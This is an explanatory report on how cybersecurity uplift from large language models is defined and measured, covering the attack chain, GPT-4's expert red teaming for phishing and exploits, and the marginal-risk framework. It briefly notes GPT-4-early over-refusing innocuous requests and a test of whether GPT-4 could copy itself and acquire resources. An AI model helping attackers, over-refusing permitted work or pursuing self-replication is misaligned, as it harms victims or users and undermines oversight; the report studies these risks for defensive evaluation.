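# Cybersecurity uplift from large language models: how the hazard was named and how it is measured

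## What uplift to attackers means

Cybersecurity uplift is the ability to attack computer systems that a person gains from an AI model, beyond what they could do without it. The models here are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code, answer questions in ordinary language and write software. Newer ones can also operate other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI listed cybersecurity among the risks it examined for its model GPT-4 in March 2023, though its testers found GPT-4 weak at attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that met the company's own highest cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its member companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

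Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker achieves without it, so establishing it requires observing both. A demonstration that a model can write a piece of attack code doesn't show what the attacker could have achieved without the model.

### The stages of an intrusion

Network defenders describe an attack as a chain because an intruder has to complete a series of steps, and failure at one of them can stop the attack. A widely used version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses it to sort the ways AI might help an attacker. Four broader stages are enough here: gathering information, getting in, extending access and reaching the goal.

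An attacker usually begins by finding out who works at the target, what software it runs, and whether anyone has already published a flaw in that software. Nearly all of this is desk work, which language models do well. They can explain an unfamiliar product, translate a foreign web page or summarise a long technical notice, though a patient person with a search engine could do the same work more slowly. When Rodriguez and colleagues catalogued recorded attempts to misuse AI, the entries for this stage included research on publicly reported flaws and efforts to make sense of a public database of an organisation's staff.

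Attackers get into a system through its software or its people. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is a zero-day. Once the maker has issued a fix, the flaw counts as a known vulnerability, and the attacker has to find systems whose owners have not yet installed the update. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, reports that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days.

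A model can help on this route by reading code and pointing out possible weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes models' particular strength at finding flaws in publicly available code to the large amount of training data.

Attackers can gain access through people by social engineering, which means deceiving someone into giving access or information. The most familiar form is phishing, in which emails try to extract a password or get the reader to open a harmful attachment. Spear-phishing targets a chosen individual. Attackers can use a model to draft and translate these messages. Bad grammar used to give many of them away, but the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* warned in January 2024 that generative AI could already produce messages without such mistakes.

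Intruders often have to extend their access beyond the first machine they reach to get to the one that matters. They need to gain wider permissions, move from computer to computer inside the network (lateral movement) and stay unnoticed. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar system or interpret an error message, but conditions change as the intruder acts, and pasting questions into a chat window is slow. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected minimal or no uplift in lateral movement for any class of attacker. Later data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fit that expectation reasonably well. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, of which only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement. Those 54 scored well above the average on Anthropic's risk scale.

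In the last stage of an attack, the intruder does what they broke in to do, such as copying data, locking files and demanding a ransom, or disrupting a service. Stolen data is bulky and most of it is of little interest, so a model that summarises it quickly helps the thief find the part worth money. The NCSC expected this to raise the impact of attacks.

In all these cases, the model advises and a human acts. A model connected to tools, called an agent, can repeatedly issue a command, read the result and choose the next command. In principle, it can carry out any stage of an attack itself, including the live work inside a network, for which few attackers had used models. How much of an attack it can complete depends largely on whether it can keep a long operation on track. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described agents that lost their place and could not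 recover from simple errors, and it reported no known real attack that AI had conducted from end to end.

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the post was prompted by two models solving the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

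### Three forms of uplift

Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. They treat autonomous systems as a further source of risk. Adjusting these categories slightly, according to who gains and what the model replaces, helps in interpreting the evidence.

A model may enable a novice to do what only skilled people could do before. For example, a swindler who speaks no Polish could use a model to pose, in writing, as the accounts department of a Polish company's supplier, instead of needing an accomplice who writes good business Polish. Most of the thresholds that developers have set concern this form of uplift, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "non-expert uplift". The gain can be large and still leave the novice far behind a professional, which is why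 the NCSC qualified its 2024 forecast of significant uplift for unskilled criminals with the words "from low base".

A model may let a skilled attacker work faster or at lower cost. Suppose an experienced thief has ten thousand stolen emails in four languages and wants the dozen that mention a coming merger. Finding them would take the thief a few weeks alone, or an afternoon with a model. The thief gains no new ability but can start on the next victim weeks earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues regard falling cost as the main danger from frontier AI in cybersecurity. Complex attacks have been limited to well-resourced groups because some stages take so much work; a single zero-day, for example, can take months of expert work. Developers' frameworks have covered these groups less, although the Frontier Model Forum concedes that they may be able to do the most harm.

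A step may also become automatic, so that one person can attack many targets at once. A telephone fraudster can hold only one conversation at a time, but a program that conducts the conversations itself can hold thousands, with the fraudster stepping in only when a victim is ready to pay. The model replaces human attention, which limits every attack that a person has to steer.

The forms run into one another in practice. The NCSC expects skilled criminals to package AI tools and sell them as a service, so that an expert's gain becomes a novice's gain a little later. It is still worth keeping them apart, because they act on different terms of a simple sum:

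expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × loss from each success

Novices who become able to attack add to the number of attempts, probably against poorly defended targets. An expert with more time can make more attempts or prepare each one better. Automation can increase the number of successful attacks even when it makes each attempt less effective. A telephone fraud that works once in 200 calls is hardly worth a caller's time, but a program that places 100,000 calls at that rate will reach 500 victims. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether many slightly better novices are more worrying than one much stronger group.

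### Capability, uplift and risk

Uplift is what a model adds to what a particular attacker can do, whereas capability is what the model can do in a test. The risk that matters for policy is marginal risk, the expected harm a model adds given existing tools and defences. People often confuse these, usually by quoting a test score as if it measured danger.

Suppose a tester sets up 100 servers, each with a known vulnerability, and an attacker using a model breaks into 90 of them. The same kind of attacker, using a free scanning program that has been around for years, breaks into 88. The model's capability is 90 servers and its uplift is two. If the attacker's real targets have all installed their updates, neither tool gets into any of them, and the model adds no harm. If there were no free scanner and the targets had not installed their updates, the same score of 90 would mean a great deal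 of harm.

Results from real tests carry over poorly to other settings. A common format is the capture-the-flag contest, in which players attack a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest in 2025 but solved no challenges in a professional one. It adds that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. Most tests also examine one skill at a time, but uplift depends on the step that holds the attacker back, which Rodriguez and colleagues call the bottleneck. A model that halves the time for an easy step changes very little if the attacker spends three months stuck on the next one.

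A model could also fail every hard exploitation task and still add to the harm. Hacking contests don't score fluent translation, for example, but it may be most of what a phishing gang needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated the added risk from the AI available at the time across a range of attack scenarios, and found the largest increase in a simple phishing scenario.

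### How cyber differs from biological weapons

Discussions of dangerous AI capabilities usually group cyberattacks with biological weapons. The two hazards differ in ways that affect what researchers can measure and how people should respond to the results.

Researchers who study cyber risk have many incidents to examine, unlike those who study biological attacks, which are so rare that almost no record exists. The UK's critical infrastructure alone faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. With so many attacks, it is hard to separate any effect of AI from the large and growing number that would have happened anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

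An attacker can often tell within seconds whether an exploit works, and can rehearse on a private copy of the software. Rodriguez and colleagues could score their tests by looking for the hidden text in the model's output. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures before learning whether the advice was good. A study that measured how much AI helps with weapons development might also break national law or an international treaty, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks instead. Quick feedback makes cyber easier to study. It also means an agent loses little by failing and can try again, so automation is more promising for an attacker in cyber than in a laboratory.

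Searching for vulnerabilities is dual-use. The work is the same whoever does it, and NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that it is useful for developers but that attackers can also use what it finds. Biology is dual-use as well, since much of the knowledge that could help make a weapon also serves medicine. In software, though, discovering a flaw leads much more directly to a remedy, because a maker who learns of it can write a fix and send it to every user. This was happening on a large scale in late 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

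That could mean that defenders were ahead, or only that attackers were slow to act; Horne expected a sharp rise in incidents. His agency believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can change them, but it adds that this is "not a given". A fix protects only those who install it. Dual use also makes refusal imprecise, since a request to find the flaws in a program can look the same from a security engineer as from a thief, and refusing both hampers the engineer.

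### What each kind of evidence can answer

Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model before release, can show whether a determined and knowledgeable person can get dangerous help from it. It provides little evidence of how much of that help is new, because measuring that requires comparing the model with search engines, existing attack tools and hired expertise.

Controlled experiments come closest to measuring uplift. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how the groups perform. The results are specific to the people and tasks tested. Tests of models working alone, in capture-the-flag contests or on cyber ranges (simulated networks built for practice), measure capability rather than uplift. They are easy to repeat, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model's training data may include published solutions and that a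 range may have no defenders.

Records of misuse show what attackers do with language models, but they cover only attackers who were caught. Intelligence and security agencies can add classified information and a judgement about which groups are likely to gain, though outsiders cannot fully check their reasoning. Numerical models are used to estimate the added harm from all this evidence, and the estimate is only as good as its assumptions. Developers and regulators set thresholds for how much capability or uplift should oblige a company to act before anyone knows the size of the harm.

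## How expert testers judged GPT-4

OpenAI's own evidence about GPT-4 and cyberattacks came from expert red teaming, reported in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023. The testers found GPT-4 useful for writing phishing emails and explaining some flaws in code, but weak at most other work an intruder has to do.

OpenAI introduced the testing by saying that GPT-4's additional capabilities led to "new risk surfaces", meaning new places where harm could arise. Cybersecurity was hardly a new risk, since researchers had been warning about AI-assisted attacks for five years, and some of those warnings came from OpenAI.

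### Five years of warnings

In February 2017, specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might deliberately misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported their conclusions a year later. Its argument about cyberattacks was mostly about labour. A generic phishing email reaches many people but fools few. Spear-phishing works better, but somebody has to pick the target, study the target's contacts and write a message that fits, so attackers have to trade scale against effectiveness.

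Brundage and colleagues reasoned that automating part of the work would ease the trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of attacks. More people could carry out targeted attacks, existing attackers could launch them more often, and more victims would be worth targeting. An attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. OpenAI made much the same argument about GPT-4 five years later.

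Brundage and colleagues admitted in 2018 that the evidence was thin. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although they pointed out that investigators would struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. The known examples came from security researchers, such as a team at the company ZeroFox whose program wrote tailored tweets to get people to click on a link. The automated hacking system that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, did badly when it then faced human experts. Even so, 62% of respondents to a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, thought attackers would be using AI within twelve months.

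OpenAI looked for signs of such attacks when it released GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named phishing and pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust) among the activities that better machine-written text could assist. To track less skilled criminals, they monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss malware and fraud. They found much discussion of misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2 in spring 2019, then fewer experiments and no successful deployments. The discussion tended to follow press coverage.

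State-backed groups do not discuss their operations on forums, so Brown and colleagues asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no discernible change since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth a serious investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text. Brown and colleagues concluded that the threat was not immediate and that reliability was the main factor to monitor. A disinformation bot that makes sense 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, and that person's time limits the size of the operation.

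The next review tested a model's hacking skills directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on public code, with simple scanning programs that check source code for known kinds of weakness. They found no case in which Codex gave better or more efficient results. Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write ordinary pieces of code that might go into one. For phishing, it had no advantage over language models trained on normal text. On the forums, people were enthusiastic about automating programming but did not mention using language models to write malware.

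Chen and colleagues therefore judged that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", but they did not expect this to last. Scanning programs miss flaws that depend on the software's purpose, such as a payment system letting the wrong employee approve a transfer. Chen and colleagues expected sufficiently capable models to be very good at finding such flaws.

By 2023, OpenAI had reviewed the cyber risks of two models and found little to report either time. For GPT-4, it used outside testers. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI had made only preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex, and began bringing in outside testers in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an image generator.

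### Why cybersecurity was on the list

OpenAI picked fields where people had previously observed risks in language models and other AI systems, and fields where users were showing more interest in applying the models. These were the main reasons it gave, though it said there were others.

For cybersecurity, "observed" was too strong a word. OpenAI cited two works to support the claim. One of them, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), lists help with code for cyberattacks as an "anticipated risk" and notes that establishing its likelihood would take further analysis. Weidinger and colleagues extrapolated from the coding assistants of the time, whose code people still had to correct. They reasoned that the code would need less correction as the tools improved, and that someone could then use them to produce malware.

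The other work, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), concerns Codex. Hazard analysis comes from safety-critical engineering, where engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and the conditions that would lead to each, then judge how probable and severe each harm is. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that this is hard to do for machine learning because its failures are poorly understood, so they began by measuring what Codex could do. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. A model with that limitation was still some way from being a threat to computer networks. Both works were careful attempts to foresee harm, but neither gave OpenAI a record of language models helping real attackers.

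OpenAI published no figures on user interest, so outsiders cannot check the second reason. According to the later account by Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities for testing, because they saw early test results first and knew what abilities to expect. Outside experts then narrowed or widened the areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, autonomous behaviour and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity was very likely on the list before the first security specialist tried the model.

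Ahmad and colleagues suggest several questions for cyber testers, including where a model's abilities meaningfully change the risk, whether through speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or the expertise an attacker needs. GPT-4's testers could answer this question about uplift only in part.

### How OpenAI ran the tests

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. It eventually recruited more than 50, from fields including nuclear risk, chemistry, law, education and healthcare. The company took the term "red team" from security, where it traditionally means a group that attacks its own organisation's defences to find weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that it was using the term more loosely, and that clearer terms would help avoid false assurance.

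OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It started with a guess about which areas carried the most risk, had the experts probe those areas, and revised that guess based on what they found. It then added safeguards and tested again.

OpenAI reported on two versions of the model. It trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with very few safety measures, and trained GPT-4-launch to also be helpful and harmless. The early version shows what the model can do when it does not refuse, and comparing the two shows what the safeguards achieve. OpenAI left out the raw model, without either kind of training, because the experts found it too hard to use. The experts worked with early versions and with predecessors of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI's staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

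For openly harmful requests, OpenAI printed pairs of answers in which the early version of GPT-4 complied and the launch version declined. The cybersecurity section has only one answer, from the launch version, in which the model listed five weaknesses in a sample of code and suggested fixes for most of them. OpenAI had trained this version to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and had expanded its monitoring, but the model answered this request, which OpenAI presented as an example of dual use.

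OpenAI acknowledged that choosing testers for their research or experience in each field favoured people with university degrees or industry careers, and that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought these backgrounds had influenced how the testers interpreted risks, and that its way of finding testers probably favoured concerns already common in universities and AI firms.

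In cybersecurity, a panel like this could underestimate or overestimate how much a model would help an attacker. A security professional who writes good English gains little from a model that does the same, and may underrate how much it would help a fraudster who writes English poorly. The professional may also overrate how much the model's explanations would help a beginner, because an expert immediately spots and works around false technical statements that would leave a beginner stuck.

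### What the testers found

OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could help someone discover, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. It could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. OpenAI did not consider this a special ability, since GPT-4 could explain other code just as well. The model did poorly at building exploits for the vulnerabilities the experts had identified.

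That fits GPT-4's record as a programmer. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the coding practice site Leetcode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. Building an exploit is usually more like solving the hard problems.

Other experts tested whether GPT-4 improved on current social engineering tools for choosing targets, spear-phishing and bait-and-switch phishing, in which the victim is promised one thing and gets another. OpenAI reported that the model was not a ready-made upgrade because it struggled with factual tasks, such as listing targets and working recent information into a message. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, so it could hardly have known about a company's recent hires unless it was told.

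GPT-4 wrote realistic phishing messages once a tester supplied background on the target. One expert used it in an ordinary phishing workflow to draft emails aimed at the employees of a particular company. This finding comes closest, of all the cyber findings, to showing help that a criminal could have used immediately.

OpenAI also thought that GPT-4 might speed up some of the reading in a cyber operation, such as going through audit logs (a system's records of who did what) or summarising data collected in an attack. OpenAI found no improvement over existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or navigating a network. GPT-4 was less effective than existing tools for more complex work, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities.

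OpenAI attributed GPT-4's weakness at cyberattacks to two limitations. The model tended to "hallucinate", or state false things with confidence. An attacker who asks which version of a program a server is running and gets an invented answer loses time, and may be detected after acting on it. The model's context window, which limits how much text it can process at once, was also far too small for most software that an attacker cares about.

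The second limitation was already easing by the time of the release. The Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and one of the tasks was a phishing attack on a particular person. The center found the model ineffective at copying itself, but OpenAI noted that the center never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The cybersecurity experts also worked with earlier versions, so the public probably received a model somewhat better at cybersecurity work than the ones the experts had judged.

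GPT-4 helped an attacker write a better email near the beginning of an intrusion and summarize the stolen files faster at the end, but it offered only explanations for the technical work in between.

### Lower costs without much more ability

In its overview of the findings, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's cyber capabilities were "not vastly superior to previous generations" but that the model continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps" in a successful attack.

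A model can speed up one step of an attack without making the attacker more skilled. Suppose a fraudster needs 40 minutes to research a target and 20 minutes to write the email, which allows eight emails in an eight-hour day. If a model cuts the writing to two minutes, the fraudster can send eleven. Even instant writing would raise the total only to twelve, because the research, which GPT-4 did badly, would still take 40 minutes.

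The claim of a "trend" is harder to defend, because OpenAI's earlier papers don't show costs for attackers falling. The threat analysts consulted in 2020 had seen no convincing demonstration that language models beat existing methods, and Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that Codex was no more efficient or effective than conventional tools. On that record, GPT-4 would have started the trend. The quality of generated text had been improving, and Brown and colleagues had already called it a concerning milestone that people found it difficult to tell several paragraphs by GPT-3 from human writing. Better text is a reason to expect lower costs for attackers, but nobody had measured those costs, and OpenAI's sentence allows for this with the word "potentially."

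The sentence also makes a different comparison from the detailed findings. It compares GPT-4 with "previous generations" of language models, whereas the cybersecurity section mostly compares it with existing security tools. An attacker choosing what to use needs the second comparison, because a model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still be worse than a free scanner, or improve only slightly and become better than the scanner.

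### Whether it was too early to name the hazard

The argument for naming cybersecurity as a hazard in 2023 starts with the models' improvement at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 67%, up from 48% for GPT-3.5, the previous model. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's results on part of this test before training was complete, by extrapolating from models that used as little as a thousandth of the computing power. A company that can see its next model getting better at programming has good reason to expect it to get better at hacking too, though OpenAI cautioned that some abilities remained hard to predict.

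Preparation also takes time. OpenAI had to recruit specialists, teach the model what to refuse and build systems to detect abuse, and it could not have done all this in the week after a dangerous result. An early test is useful even when the model fails it, because later testers can see what has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) already included a scorecard running from low to critical, and in September 2026 the company released a model that met its highest cyber threshold. These later events support the decision to test early, though nobody could have cited them in 2023.

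Three years earlier, however, OpenAI's own advisers had seen little reason for attackers to invest in language models that did not clearly beat existing methods, and GPT-4 did not beat those methods in the technical stages of an attack. Warnings in this field had also tended to be premature. Most of the people surveyed at Black Hat had expected attackers to be using AI within a year, but OpenAI's later searches of criminal forums found no successful use. The searches could have missed such use, because phishing emails don't show who or what wrote them.

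Naming a hazard can also cause problems. OpenAI found that GPT-4-early tended to refuse innocuous requests and hedge too much, which is a particular nuisance in a dual-use field. Publicity may also do harm if criminals' interest in language models follows the news, as Brown and colleagues had observed. If OpenAI recruited people who shared its existing worries, their agreement that cybersecurity deserved attention is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 50 people chosen some other way.

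These objections weaken the claim about falling costs more than the case for listing cybersecurity as a category. Listing it committed OpenAI to testing for it and taking some precautions. GPT-4's steadily improving ability and a plausible route to harm were enough to justify that. But the claim that the model was continuing to make attacks cheaper was a factual one about attackers, and it needed evidence from people doing the work with and without the model.

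### What the testing left out

OpenAI came closer to such evidence for weapons than for cyberattacks. To find out whether GPT-4 could help someone seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, testers chose a set of questions and researched them with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. The comparison was informal, but it was the right kind, because it measured the difference in time between two ways of doing the same task.

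In cybersecurity the baseline was "existing tools". OpenAI did not name the tools or say who was operating them, and the comparison depends a good deal on both. A scanning program may find more flaws than GPT-4 does, but a beginner may not understand its list. If GPT-4 explains the list, it helps the beginner even though it finds fewer flaws than the scanner. Comparing the model with the tool doesn't measure the value of using them together. OpenAI hinted at this value when it wrote that GPT-4 might lower costs by enhancing existing security tools.

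The evaluation had no control group working without the model, so the finding that GPT-4 was "effective" at drafting realistic phishing content is an expert's opinion of the emails. OpenAI did not report sending them to anyone, or how many recipients would have fallen for an email the same expert wrote unaided.

OpenAI also did not publish any numbers for this part of the work, such as how many of the 50 or more experts worked on cybersecurity, how long they spent or how many exploits they asked for. "Performed poorly" could mean one success in ten attempts or none in a hundred. OpenAI said it had hand-picked the examples it printed. A team that wanted to repeat the exercise on the next model to see whether it had improved would have had to start from scratch.

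Ahmad and colleagues recommend outside testers for areas where reliable benchmarks do not yet exist and nobody is sure what a good one would measure. The testers explore, and developers can later turn their findings into repeatable tests. Exploration is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. One realistic phishing email is enough to establish that GPT-4 could write one, but the experts' failure to get working exploits might have reflected the model, the version they had, or the way they used it. The system card's reassuring findings were therefore less certain than its worrying ones. Computer scientists at the University of Illinois later connected GPT-4 to an automation framework and had it carry out exploits on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities*.

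The testing also did not estimate how likely misuse was. In the section on weapons, OpenAI stated that the red team had assessed the model's capabilities and that its work was not meant to estimate the probability of anyone using the model to develop such weapons. The cybersecurity section has neither a similar disclaimer nor an estimate. The experts could say qualitatively that one kind of attempt had become easier to prepare, but they had no way of knowing how many criminals would switch from the methods they already used.

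## What the help is compared with

The size of any uplift depends on the baseline, meaning the attacks, tools, skills and losses that exist without the model. OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4 with "existing tools" for hacking and mostly found it no better. The same sessions might have produced a more worrying result if the testers had compared it with a search engine, as OpenAI did for weapons research.

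Developers have not settled on one baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists four in current use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For an attacker, the more practical comparison is with the best way to do the job without the new model.

### What an attacker could use instead

Most studies compare the model with the web. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of dual-use knowledge usually do this, sometimes implicitly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amazon's safety framework, in which the threshold for cyberattacks depends on uplift beyond public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Search is free, and researchers can easily give it to a control group. But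 it only finds pages, so a novice attacker may gain a great deal from a model that can interpret the error message on their screen.

Attackers have also automated parts of their work for a long time. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points to fuzzing tools, which feed a program masses of unexpected input to see what makes it fail, and to Metasploit, a free kit for people who test defences by attacking them. For a professional who knows how to use these tools, the right comparison is between what they can do with a model's help and what they can already do with the tools.

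Criminals who can't break into a network can get access from others who can. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 30% of the ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, double the share in 2024. The median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's software during the original infection. A ransomware gang with such a supplier already has a way in, so a model that finds one may save the gang money but doesn't let it do anything new.

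An attacker could also recruit a skilled accomplice, but that is expensive. To estimate what famous attacks would cost to repeat, Rodriguez and colleagues priced a security expert at $500,000 a year, or roughly $250 an hour. One of the simulated attacks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* would take an expert about 20 hours, or $5,000 at that rate. A run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The model may well fail where the expert would succeed, but $5,000 would pay for nearly 60 runs. An accomplice also wants a share of the proceeds and may talk to the police.

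The baseline that changes fastest is the set of models people can already use. Microsoft considers "currently available open-weights models", and Meta asks whether a catastrophe would happen without "this particular model". In mid-2026, the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, so an ability that is new in a closed model may be part of the baseline seven months later.

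Suppose someone with little training wants to get into a small firm's outdated server, and a new model gets them in after five hours. With invented figures for the alternatives, the same result looks like this:

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Time without the new model | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 50 hours | Ten times faster |
| A free scanning tool | 8 hours | 3 hours saved |
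| Access from a criminal supplier | 1 hour, plus a fee | 4 hours lost, fee saved |
| A skilled accomplice | 3 hours, plus a share of the proceeds | 2 hours lost, share saved |
| Last year's model | 6 hours | 1 hour saved |

The sensible baseline is the best alternative that a particular attacker could really get, so a study has to say who the attacker is. A teenager without money or contacts probably has only the search engine, the scanner and last year's model, while a ransomware gang can use anything in the table. If the study doesn't specify the attacker, a company that wants to reassure people can choose last year's model as the baseline and a critic who wants to alarm them can choose the search engine, without either miscalculating.

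### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues argued that the relevant measure for open-weight models is marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall them or monitor how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. Critics had listed the harm this might allow. In response, Kapoor and colleagues adapted a six-step analysis from threat modelling, the method security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Their cybersecurity example is the use of models to find vulnerabilities automatically.

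The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In the example, they range from individual hackers to state-sponsored groups. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them, and sophisticated attackers already use automated tools to search for flaws.

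The third step covers existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that a flaw in one layer doesn't expose everything behind it. They can run tools that detect flaws on their own systems before an attacker does, and some pay outsiders a "bug bounty" for reporting them.

The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. Closed models were not obviously safer, because a developer who monitors requests may not be able to tell criminal searches for flaws from legitimate ones. ChatGPT and Meta's open model Llama 2 both found a recently published flaw in code that Kapoor and colleagues gave them.

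The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. The last step is to state the assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

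Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection was low. When they applied the same framework to sexual images made of real people without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. They also used it to grade seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The cybersecurity study was by Seger and colleagues, who discussed the creation of malware without identifying the attackers or saying how common such attacks already were. They also made no comparison with closed models or with information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

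The example given by Kapoor and colleagues is weakest at the fourth step. Not knowing of any successful misuse is weak evidence, because successful attackers have good reason to hide their methods. The conclusion also dates from February 2024 and covers only one use of the models; Kapoor and colleagues said that malware needed its own analysis. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, which gives considerable reason to doubt the assumption of a stable balance. Anyone applying the framework now would have to redo steps four to six.

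According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model, because their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

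### When each model looks harmless beside the last

A more basic objection is that marginal risk can stay small while the total grows. Suppose a country loses $1 billion a year to cyberattacks, and each new model raises that loss by 5% over the previous level. A developer who considers any increase under 10% negligible will approve every release. After fifteen releases, the annual loss will be about $2.08 billion.

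This is usually called the "boiling frog" problem, and it gets worse with more developers. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of 10%. The post also points out that a company can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace.

One reply is to keep the concept of marginal risk but measure it from a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example, the second model brings the total increase over the original $1 billion to 10.25%, so it fails the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators first decide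 how much risk is tolerable, then compare marginal risk with that level. It adds that better defences can keep marginal risk low even while uplift increases.

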